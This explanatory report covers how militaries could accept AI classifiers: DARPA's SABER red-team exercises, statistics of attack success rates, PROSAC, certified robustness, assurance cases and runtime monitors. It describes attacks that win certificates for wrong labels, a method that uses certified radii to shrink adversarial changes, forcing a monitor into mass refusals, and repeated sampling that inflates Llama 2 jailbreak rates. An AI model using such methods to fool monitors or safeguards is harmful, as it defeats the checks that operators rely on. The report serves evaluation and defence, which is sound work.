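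A physical test is slower but more revealing. The red team might design a patch, a printed pattern that causes a model to err, then attach it to a truck and fly a drone past. A patch that works perfectly as an image file may fail outdoors because of glare, weather or the angle of view. Each attempt requires a flight, so the team can make far fewer of them.

DARPA's SABER programme goes further, with field exercises against complete military systems. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the Department of Defense has only a limited ability to test deployed systems for these weaknesses, and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The programme aims to build a model red team for ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

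DARPA planned two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle driving to a set destination. In the second, it tries to reduce the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that helicopter-type drones complete. The team receives no passwords or model weights beforehand, but it may break into a computer to steal the weights, use them to design a better patch, and place the patch in the vehicle's path. It may also interfere with the sensors electronically.

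Even these exercises exclude some attacks an enemy could use. The team may not take over the steering without attacking an AI component, though tampering with the computer that runs the model counts as such an attack, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The programme covers models that interpret data and excludes language models.

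The solicitation scores the red team's effectiveness as

1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect each term's importance. Suppose each weight is one third. An attack that cuts a vehicle's speed by 40 per cent, with a T of 0.5 and a C of 0.4, scores 2. An attack that cuts it by only 10 per cent also scores 2 if T and C are both 0.3. The score suits a research programme that wants quick, cheap and damaging attacks, and DARPA set a target of raising it 40 per cent above its starting level by the end of each exercise. A buyer would learn more from P, because a vehicle's loss of speed directly affects whether it can do its job.

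The programme is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The solicitation allows 24 months and schedules the vehicle exercise for months 5 to 13 and the drone exercise for months 14 to 22. If the 24 months began with the February award, the vehicle exercise would finish in early 2027. No exercise results are public yet, so SABER shows what a realistic acceptance test could look like but not how well one works.

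### Terms that give the rate a meaning

For a success rate to mean anything, a contract has to fix at least four things:

- The goal. Making a classifier label a truck as a civilian bus is harder than making it give any wrong label.
- The number of attempts per input, and whether a single success is enough.
- The attack set, including the team's knowledge, time and equipment.
- The denominator, which may be all attempts, all inputs, or only the inputs that the system handled correctly before the attack.

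The attack set should include attacks designed against the supplier's defence, because Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported.

A usable clause might specify a test on 40 trucks that the drone reports correctly without interference. The red team may make up to five passes at each truck, using printed patches of at most one square metre. The drone fails if the patches cause it to miss more than two of the trucks at least once each.

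In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on language models, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which testers can define only by stating the threat model. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and measure them accurately.

Their main example concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. An earlier study reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new method and 31 per cent for an established one against the same version of Llama 2. For each request, the new method generated 392 responses and kept the most promising, while the established method generated only one. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 independent responses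 will succeed. The extra tries alone could therefore explain the gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues also submitted unaltered harmful requests 50 times each to a smaller Llama 2 model, using settings that made its responses vary widely. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. A separate comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported an 88 per cent success rate for the best method on the same model. The two studies judged success with different software, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of elaborate attacks may come from repetition. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that gives an attacker several tries.

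The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, is another source of error. If the true success rate is s, the average measured rate is

hs + f(1 − s)

where h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50 per cent. The judge is right about 80 per cent of the outputs from each. It still reports 60 per cent for one system and 46 per cent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. In real data that they cite from another group, a change of judge reversed which of two Claude models appeared safer.

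Judging whether an attack on a classifier succeeded is easy when each picture has a known correct label. It is harder on a test range, where a drone may lose track of a truck because of an adversarial patch or a passing cloud. The test team therefore needs comparison flights without the patch, under similar conditions. Otherwise it may count the drone's ordinary failures as successful attacks, or a supplier may attribute successful attacks to other causes.

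A ministry also cannot rank two suppliers by success rates from their own red teams. It needs the same team, rules and budget for both, and a judge whose error rates it has checked on each system.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

If a red team makes 300 attempts with one kind of attack and none succeeds, the buyer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the attack's success rate is below about 1 per cent. This assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance p of success. The probability of 300 failures is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 per cent for p = 1 per cent and smaller for any higher p.

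If n attempts all fail, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the attack success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Bringing that limit down to 5 per cent takes 59 failed attempts, and bringing it down to 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000. Attack software can easily make that many attempts, but a programme that has to fly each one probably cannot afford them. Small tests leave wide margins of error. In the clause with 40 trucks, a drone that missed two would pass, yet its true miss rate per truck could be as high as about 15 per cent at the same confidence level.

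The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are ten passes over each of 30 trucks, and all the passes over a given truck tend to end the same way, the test has produced closer to 30 independent results than 300. The upper limit then rises to about 9.5 per cent.

A low rate per attempt may offer little protection against an enemy who can keep trying. With a 1 per cent chance each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

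1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

An attack that succeeds in 1 per cent of independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5 per cent, the rate per attempt must be no more than about 0.05 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes more than 5,800 test attempts without a success. How much this matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A truck crew may get one as a drone passes overhead, while an intruder on the data link may get thousands.

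The 63 per cent figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If 1 per cent of trucks are always vulnerable to a patch and the rest never are, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen truck still have only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's responses more random, the average success rate for a single try stayed at about 20 per cent across most settings. But the success rate over 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. A buyer who expects repeated attacks should therefore have the red team attack each input repeatedly, instead of extrapolating from single attempts.

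### PROSAC and statements about a population

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu et al., 2025) describes a more ambitious method that allows for an attacker who tunes the attack. The method uses attack results to make a statement about the whole population from which the test images came, with a stated probability of error. The paper presents it as a way to meet regulations that demand evidence of robustness.

The buyer first sets a ceiling r on the adversarial risk, which is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. In the opening example, where the attack success rate per image was 30 per cent, the adversarial risk is 27 per cent, because the denominator is all 1,000 images. The buyer also sets an error probability ζ. If the true risk exceeds r, the procedure may declare the model safe with a probability of at most ζ. (The PROSAC papers write α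 for the ceiling, which is unrelated to the failure probability α of a smoothing certificate.)

The tester draws n images independently from the population, runs the attack with one choice of settings and counts the successes, k. If k/n is below r, the tester calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few successes if the true risk were at least r:

p-value = the smaller of exp(−n·D) and e·P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k)

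Here D = (k/n)·ln((k/n)/r) + (1 − k/n)·ln((1 − k/n)/(1 − r)), and Bin(n, r) is the number of successes in n independent tries that each succeed with probability r. If there are no successes, the first expression becomes (1 − r)ⁿ, the same calculation used earlier for 300 failed attempts.

The tester repeats this for the other settings the attacker could choose and keeps the largest p-value. The model passes only if that value is no more than ζ. Because the model has to pass at its worst setting, a supplier gains nothing by choosing settings at which the attack works badly. When there are too many settings to try, the tester uses a search algorithm to look for the worst one and has to apply a stricter threshold than ζ, because the search may miss it.

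The first version of *PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a 10 per cent ceiling on the attack success rate and an error probability of 5 per cent. With these settings, a model passes if the attack succeeds on no more than about 80 images. This limit is stricter than the ceiling because the attack may, by chance, succeed less often on the sample than it would on images in general.

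The results also show how much the statement depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It passed at an ℓ2 distance of 0.16 against an attack that sees only the model's outputs, but failed at 0.026 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which use the model's weights. Both results are valid, but a contractor who reported only the first would give a very misleading picture. The version published in 2025 used a different set of attacks and again found that larger models were generally more robust.

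For a named attack, a PROSAC result is therefore more useful to a buyer than a success rate alone, because it covers all the attack's settings and new images from the same population. It does not cover a different attack or a larger distance, and a result for ImageNet photographs does not apply to aerial pictures of trucks.

### Attacks that nobody tried

Each of these bounds treats the attempts as a sample, so it applies only to the population they came from, which is the attacks the red team knew how to carry out. An enemy looks for whatever works rather than picking from that population at random. If 300 printed patches fail, a laser aimed at the camera could still succeed anywhere from zero to 100 per cent of the time, and more attempts with patches would not narrow that range.

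Supporters of red-team acceptance can reply that all weapons testing is limited to known threats. Engineers fire known types of round at new armour and test a missile's seeker against known decoys, and armies buy the equipment without proof that it will work against weapons nobody has built. A robustness certificate is similarly limited, since it guarantees nothing about perturbations larger than its radius.

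This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but the comparison with armour is imperfect. A new anti-tank round usually takes years to develop and manufacture. A new attack on a classifier may be a file that an opponent can copy at almost no cost, and it could work on every drone that runs the same model. A red-team result is therefore likely to go out of date faster than an armour test.

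Repeated testing can reduce this risk. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA describes the SABER exercises as more than one-off checks and wants a red team that keeps adopting new attack techniques. A ministry that accepts systems on attack success could similarly reserve a contractual right to repeat the test at fixed intervals and whenever a relevant new attack appears. If the system failed, the supplier would have to retrain it under the warranty.

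## Whether a narrow guarantee misleads the buyer or strengthens an assurance case

A right to repeat the test lets a buyer replace an outdated red-team result, but it doesn't prevent the buyer from misreading a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", because people who feel protected stop looking for other weaknesses.

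The opposing view is that a narrow proof is sound evidence for an equally narrow claim. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) supply much of the technical basis for this view in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp stands for a family of distances that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) They call resistance to small changes a minimal requirement for models in security-critical work, but acknowledge that the practical impact of this research remains unclear.

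### Certificates for pictures that an attacker has altered

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a guaranteed distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right, although researchers often describe it as a distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose an intruder alters a picture of a truck so heavily that the classifier labels it a bus, and would still do so if the pixels shifted a little further. The smoothing procedure will issue a valid certificate for "bus". They conclude in their first theorem that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether somebody has attacked the input.

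Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used their Shadow Attack to produce altered pictures that receive a certificate for the wrong label. A standard attack keeps the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance from the original picture small, but the Shadow Attack lets that distance grow and instead penalises noticeable changes, such as rough texture and shifts in colour balance. It also searches for a change that makes the same wrong label win across hundreds of noisy copies, which earns the certificate. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had a mean certified radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for unaltered ones. On ImageNet with the same noise, the altered pictures had the smaller mean radius, 0.38 against 0.61. A large radius is therefore not evidence that a picture is genuine, although attackers do not always obtain one.

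*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) describes a stealthier version, GhostCert, which changes only the regions of a picture that most influence the classifier and follows the outlines of objects. Two of the paper's six authors work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In one example, the unaltered picture had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert produced a wrong label with a radius of 1.23 using a change of ℓ2 length 4, whereas the Shadow Attack used a change of more than 13. Most people in an online survey found GhostCert's pictures more natural than the Shadow Attack's, but the survey did not measure how often an analyst would notice that something was wrong.

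Both papers state that the certificates remain correct, and a theorem from Mangal and colleagues explains why. Suppose a drone receives a picture with a certificate of radius r, and the attacker can change pictures by at most r. The original must lie within r of the received picture, so the certificate guarantees that the classifier would have given both the same label, and the attack has not changed it. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert work because they change the picture by more than r, which the certificate's threat model rules out.

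The same geometry sets a minimum size for the change needed to produce a false certificate. No picture can have two labels, so the certified region around the original cannot overlap the one around the altered picture. The attacker must therefore change the picture by at least the sum of the two radii. In the GhostCert example, the sum is 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, and the attack used a change of 4. This protection matters only if something discourages the attacker from making larger changes.

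The argument is much weaker in an acceptance test, because the government chooses the images, knows that nobody has altered them and knows the correct labels. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual description of a certificate holds when the tester knows the true class. Their objection applies to the drone in flight, where nobody knows the true class.

### Constant answers and mismatched distances

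Their next example is a classifier that gives every picture the same label, like the one that always answers "no target". It is useless, but it is certified as robust on every input.

On a test with ten equally common categories, however, its certified accuracy would be 10 per cent. The example is a good reason to reject a contract clause based on the average radius or the share of inputs with a certificate. It is a weak objection to a clause based on certified accuracy on a fixed mix of images.

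Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, but they assume that images with different true labels lie at least twice the radius apart and that no change within the radius alters an image's true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for small radii and large, clear objects. They are less reliable for a vehicle so distant that it covers only a few pixels, because a small change could turn a picture of a truck into a reasonable picture of a bus.

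Cullen and colleagues' second theorem addresses the case where the certificate uses one distance and the attacker is limited in another. An ℓ∞ certificate also covers ℓ2 attacks up to the same radius. An ℓ2 certificate covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to its radius divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A successful attack may exist beyond the covered size, but the theorem does not show that one does.

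Naming the right distance in the contract solves part of this problem, but it does not answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection that ℓp distances match human vision poorly. Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp distances by arguing that nobody can define visual similarity in a form that a proof can use. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The argument from Mangal and colleagues explains why researchers certify robustness to ℓp changes, but it does not make an opponent more likely to use those changes.

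### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help the attacker. The evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a two-stage attack.

While searching for a wrong label, the attacker looks up the certified radius of the current picture. Nothing inside that radius can change the label, so the next step can go straight past it. Once the label has changed, the altered picture has a certificate for the wrong label. The attacker can then move back towards the original by almost the radius of this new certificate, and the label will stay wrong. Repeating this step shrinks the change to the picture and makes it harder to notice.

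On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack's successful changes had a median ℓ2 length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, and the attack took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for projected gradient descent, but the new attack succeeded on only 63 per cent of the pictures, compared with 82 per cent. The medians include only successes, so some of the ImageNet difference in length may come from the new attack's failure on harder pictures. The attack does not break any certificate, and on CIFAR-10 its changes were typically 56 per cent longer than the certified radius.

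The paper recommends treating certificates as highly confidential. The system should release only the label, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can recalculate the radius. A ministry can follow this advice more easily than most users, since a drone has no reason to send its radii to an opponent. The certified accuracy in a contract does not reveal the radius of any particular image, but an acceptance report that lists the radius for each image deserves more protection.

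Secrecy fails if the opponent captures a drone and extracts the model, because the opponent can then calculate the radii. But the opponent would also have the weights, which make ordinary attacks much easier, so the certificates would add to the damage without being its main cause.

### Partial protection and the risk of over-trust

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues concede that partial protection is still protection. But they argue that when suppliers market a certificate as a guarantee, buyers may neglect other security measures and developers may become complacent. They see a precedent in differential privacy, where a mathematical guarantee can become advertising material.

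There is little evidence on whether buyers would react in this way. In 2021, *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* noted that nobody had yet studied how formal verification affects people's use and adoption of software. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira and Mendes (2025) ran a preliminary study with 15 people and a larger one with 200, and concluded that users find formal verification desirable. This shows that the label appeals to users, but not that they believe it covers more than it does.

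*LeanSide* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. It describes a tool that formally checks proofs students write in ordinary language. When the tool marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident, but their confidence rose as they checked that each step matched what they had meant. One participant, however, reported feeling "extremely confident that this is correct because it is verified".

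A programme manager reading a supplier's table of radii is in a much worse position than students checking their own reasoning, because the manager did not write the proof and probably cannot follow it. There appears to be no published study of over-trust in robustness certificates themselves, so the warning about security theatre is plausible but untested. One anecdote supports it. In a Defense One commentary, Rajan and Ring, both former White House security officials, overstated what a proof covers.

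### How an assurance case confines the claim

Readers may take a narrow guarantee to cover more than it does. One remedy is to write down exactly which claim it supports and which claims still lack support, as engineers already do in an assurance case.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains how the parts of an assurance case fit together. The top claim states what the system must achieve. An argument divides this claim into subclaims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Any assumption in the argument that needs its own justification becomes a side-claim.

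A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat that claim. *Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 manifesto for stricter assurance cases, says a finished case should record which defeaters have been answered.

The following short case is for an imaginary drone that tells military trucks from civilian buses. The top claim is that, in daylight over a stated region, deliberate interference will not make the drone mislabel more vehicles than the commander can accept. The argument is that the buyer has listed every way an opponent could interfere and has evidence that each is under control.

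| Subclaim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Small digital changes to an image cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one | Certified accuracy of 60 per cent at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, on 1,000 withheld images | Supported for 60 per cent of the images and open for the rest |
| Printed patches of up to one square metre rarely hide a truck | Red-team flights in which the drone missed 2 of 40 trucks | Supported for the patches flown, with a true miss rate of up to about 15 per cent |
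| An intruder cannot make larger digital changes | None until a security team tests the data link | Unsupported |
| Lasers, decoys and camouflage nets rarely cause errors | None | Unsupported |
| Nobody has planted a backdoor in the training data | The supplier's word | Unsupported |
| The drone runs the same voting system that the laboratory certified | None until inspectors check the delivered software | Unsupported |
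| Pictures from the mission area resemble the test images | None until the drone has flown there | Unsupported |

The buyer should not accept the top claim on this evidence. The certificate and the red-team flights each support one subclaim, and neither can replace the other. A certified accuracy of 90 per cent would strengthen only the first of the seven rows.

Writing the case out also exposes a weakness in the certificate's row. If encryption keeps every intruder off the data link, nobody can make the small changes that the certificate covers, and if it fails, an intruder need not keep the changes within the certified radius of 0.5. The certificate is therefore useful only if an intruder can alter the pictures but has a reason to do it subtly, perhaps because an analyst is watching the same video. That side-claim needs evidence, which Gilmer and colleagues could not find for any real product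 or system. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem for the certificate than the existence of certified adversarial examples, because it concerns whether anyone needs the protection.

Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a card that covers what it is, who found it, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team has dealt with it. A card for the drone's certificate might record that a change longer than 0.5 can produce a certified wrong label. It would list the data link as the point of entry, authenticating the video as the remedy, the remaining risk if an opponent obtains the keys, and the need for a new review after each retraining.

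The cards draw on a review of 46 papers. Gohar and colleagues tried them on two systems but did not run a user study. They warn that teams can game an audit when nobody documents how the defeaters were found and resolved. An assurance case can therefore also be just for show, particularly if the supplier writes it and the government lacks the staff to challenge it.

### Military guidance on assurance

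Defence guidance generally favours collecting several kinds of evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the US Department of Defense use explicit assurance claims to organise evidence ranging from the origin of training data to cybersecurity test reports. Under its three-phase process, a programme prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it while the system is in service. Maintaining assurance matters for robustness certificates because retraining the model voids them.

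The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* explains that large, complex systems need a logical structure for their evidence, usually an assurance case or safety case. The binding document is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which applies to all defence projects that include AI. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

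*Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the directive tells teams to include AI risks in their broader safety cases and to address adversarial threats. Suppliers must provide assurance for their products. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory, says regular testing in adversarial scenarios is essential to keeping a system robust over time. A buyer who followed this guidance could use a certificate but would still need continuing red-teaming.

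Similarly, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) takes a risk-based approach that keeps individuals accountable for decisions made with AI. Defence Connect's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* quotes the policy's requirement for layers of control, including ongoing assurance, at every stage of a technology's life. The policy also requires the relationship between inputs and outputs to be traceable. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* questions how traceability will work for systems that learn in the field.

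NATO uses the word "certification" in another sense. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) reported that the alliance's review board had begun a standard for responsible AI and planned to complete it by the end of that year. NATO describes it as a process standard, which concerns how organisations develop and manage AI, so an organisation could satisfy such a standard without proving a radius for any model. A contract that asks only for a "certified" model risks the confusion that Cullen and colleagues fear.

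### ACAS Xu and a property that matched the need

Commanders rarely need resistance to ℓ2 changes for its own sake, so a certified radius is usually a substitute for what they want. For ACAS Xu, engineers could state a formal property much closer to the operational need. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, and it tells an aircraft which way to turn when another comes too close.

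The design relied on a large lookup table, which engineers proposed compressing into neural networks to save space. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes the result as an array of 45 networks. Each takes five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak or strong left turn, or a weak or strong right turn.

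Researchers test these networks against ten safety properties. Each property defines a region of possible encounters and the advice that is acceptable throughout it. Under one property, for example, the network must not report that the aircraft is clear of conflict when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards it. A proof of a property covers every encounter in its region, whereas a certified radius covers only inputs close to one test image.

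The proofs were often feasible, though not always easy. In *Extending Neural Network Verification* (2023), an exact analysis of one property ran out of time on three networks. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) found that some networks violated the properties it checked. Such a violation is as useful to a buyer as a proof, because it identifies a specific dangerous situation that the supplier has to correct.

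This was possible because each network has only 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, compared with 150,528 input values for a 224 by 224 colour image. The inputs are also physical quantities, so an engineer can define "straight ahead and closing" with a few inequalities, and the original table gives engineers a reference for the correct advice. A truck classifier has none of these advantages. However, a drone may contain other small networks that do, such as one that turns speed and altitude into a steering command, and a buyer could reasonably demand proof of a safety property for such a network.

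Even in this favourable case, the proven properties did not show that the system would avoid collisions. Each property covers a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them, and every turn changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of advice and manoeuvre by working backwards from unsafe states to the situations that could lead to them. They found the early prototype unsafe even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favour the system.

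In an assurance case, their result would defeat the argument that connects the ten properties to the top claim, and proving every property on every network would not repair it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) sets the more demanding goal of proving that the controller and aircraft together reach no unsafe state within a given period. That requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves. Nobody has the equivalent for a target classifier, which would be a model of everything a camera might see over a battlefield.

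### Certificates in runtime assurance

An acceptance test uses pictures chosen in advance. Runtime assurance adds a check during the mission. A simple, trusted monitor checks a more complex component and switches to a safer fallback if it detects a possible problem. For each new picture, the monitor can use a certificate to determine whether a tiny change to the input would alter the output, without needing the correct label.

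Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that releases a label only if the picture passes a certification check at a fixed radius. Otherwise the system rejects the picture or refers it to a person. Cullen and colleagues come close to supporting this use. They argue that certification gives reliable information in the field only when a certificate is absent, which is a sign that the label may be fragile.

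Suppose a drone's monitor accepts a label only if its certified radius is at least 0.5, and the classifier would correctly label an unaltered picture "truck" with a radius of 0.8. Without the monitor, an attacker needs a change larger than 0.8 to produce a wrong label. To get a wrong label past the monitor, the change must be at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, because the certified regions around the original and altered pictures cannot overlap. The monitor therefore increases the minimum change an attacker needs by the radius it requires. It does not prevent errors that occur without an attack, since a bus that the classifier confidently mistakes for a truck can still pass the check.

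The check also has to keep up with the video. Mangal and colleagues judged smoothing and linear relaxation too slow and recommended Lipschitz-bounded networks, for which developers can calculate the constant beforehand.

An opponent may also attack the monitor by making it refuse good pictures. In the GhostCert experiments, Vo and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong label on a smoothed classifier with changes of ℓ2 length 2. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, the classifier abstained on 84 per cent of the pictures, compared with only 8 per cent at both a lower and a higher noise level. If each refusal sends a picture to an analyst who can review 20 an hour, an attacker who causes 200 refusals an hour has disabled the drone without producing any wrong labels. The acceptance test should therefore include attacks that aim to cause refusals, and the contract should state how many refusals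 the crew must be able to handle.

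## How large proven radii are on realistic images, and what attacks find on the same models

The contract examples so far have used a radius of about 0.5 and a certified accuracy chosen for convenience. Published results on ImageNet show which combinations of radius and certified accuracy a supplier could deliver.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Randomized smoothing has produced the highest figures. In 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues certified 16 per cent of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and a year later Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent. Both had to train a classifier on noisy images, which lowers accuracy.

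Carlini and colleagues avoided this in 2023 with diffusion denoised smoothing, which puts a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model estimates the clean picture behind each noisy copy in one step, and the classifier's label for that estimate counts as a vote. The radius formula still holds because the denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier.

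Sometimes the denoiser changes the object in the picture into a different one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, reduced the damage by retraining the classifier only on denoised pictures that it still classifies correctly. Their method, FT-CADIS, adjusts about 1 per cent of the classifier's parameters and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 29.5 to 39.4 per cent. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead searched for the noise that misleads the denoiser most and trained the classifier on the results.

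The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The first three rows come from Jang and colleagues' compilation, except the figure at radius 3.0, which is from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). A dash means the compilation gives no figure.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
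| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 29 (57) | 19 (44) | 15 (44) | 12 (44) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | – | – |
| FT-CADIS, 2024 | 71.9 (81.1) | 60.1 (77.0) | 45.8 (77.0) | 39.4 (66.2) | 30.7 (66.2) | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 (79) | 64 (79) | 56 (79) | 40 (68) | 38 (68) | 29 (68) |

The last row is based on only 100 images, so the true figure for the 40 per cent at radius 2.0 could be anywhere from about 30 to 50 per cent. Jang and colleagues used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of about 3 points either way. Samples are small because certification is slow. Park and colleagues estimate that certifying 50,000 images with Cohen and colleagues' settings would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

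Each cell of the table gives the best result among models with different noise levels σ, so no single model achieves a whole row. With the 10,000 noisy copies that Jang and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ. Their model with σ = 0.25 therefore cannot certify anything beyond 0.8, and a buyer who wants a radius of 2.0 has to take the model with σ = 1.0 and accept its clean accuracy of 66.2 per cent. More noise also reduces the share of images certified at small radii. In Sun and colleagues' measurements of the 2019 method, the model with σ = 1.0 certified 37.8 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49.4 per cent for σ = 0.25.

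*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proposes choosing the noise level, σ, separately for each image. One smoothed classifier picks σ and a second uses it to pick the label. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, because an attacker must not be able to change either choice. On ImageNet, the paper reports gains of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The method uses about 60 per cent more computing.

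Adding more noise alone will not take certified radii far beyond 3. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) started from a classifier that labels 88.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. With diffusion denoised smoothing at σ = 1.0, it correctly labelled 62.0 per cent of 250 test images without abstaining. At σ = 2.0 the share fell to 26.8 per cent, and the paper's improved method raised it only to 32.0 per cent. These shares are for a radius of zero, where no protection is required.

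Diffusion-based methods still led in 2026. On ImageNet, the method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beat every rival in its comparison except the diffusion-based ones, though it ran 9 to 12 times faster than those.

Deterministic certificates, which carry no failure probability, are further behind. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) compares the two approaches at the very small radius of 0.14. Smoothing issued certificates for 70 per cent of ImageNet images but certified only 56 per cent with the correct label, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong label. A deterministic network from 2023 certified 35 per cent with the correct label, although the architectures differ. Hu and colleagues have since reported gains of up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz-bounded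 networks at a radius of 1.0.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0 in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The best earlier method it lists reached 29 per cent. The new calculation treats the network as linear near each image, which is only approximately true. A buyer would need proof that this approximation never overstates the radius before accepting such a figure as a certificate.

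### What a radius allows an attacker to change

A radius of 1.0 covers very little change to an image when brightness runs from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, shifts each value by 0.66 of one grey level out of 255. Stored images use whole levels, so an attacker could instead shift 43 per cent of the values by one level each.

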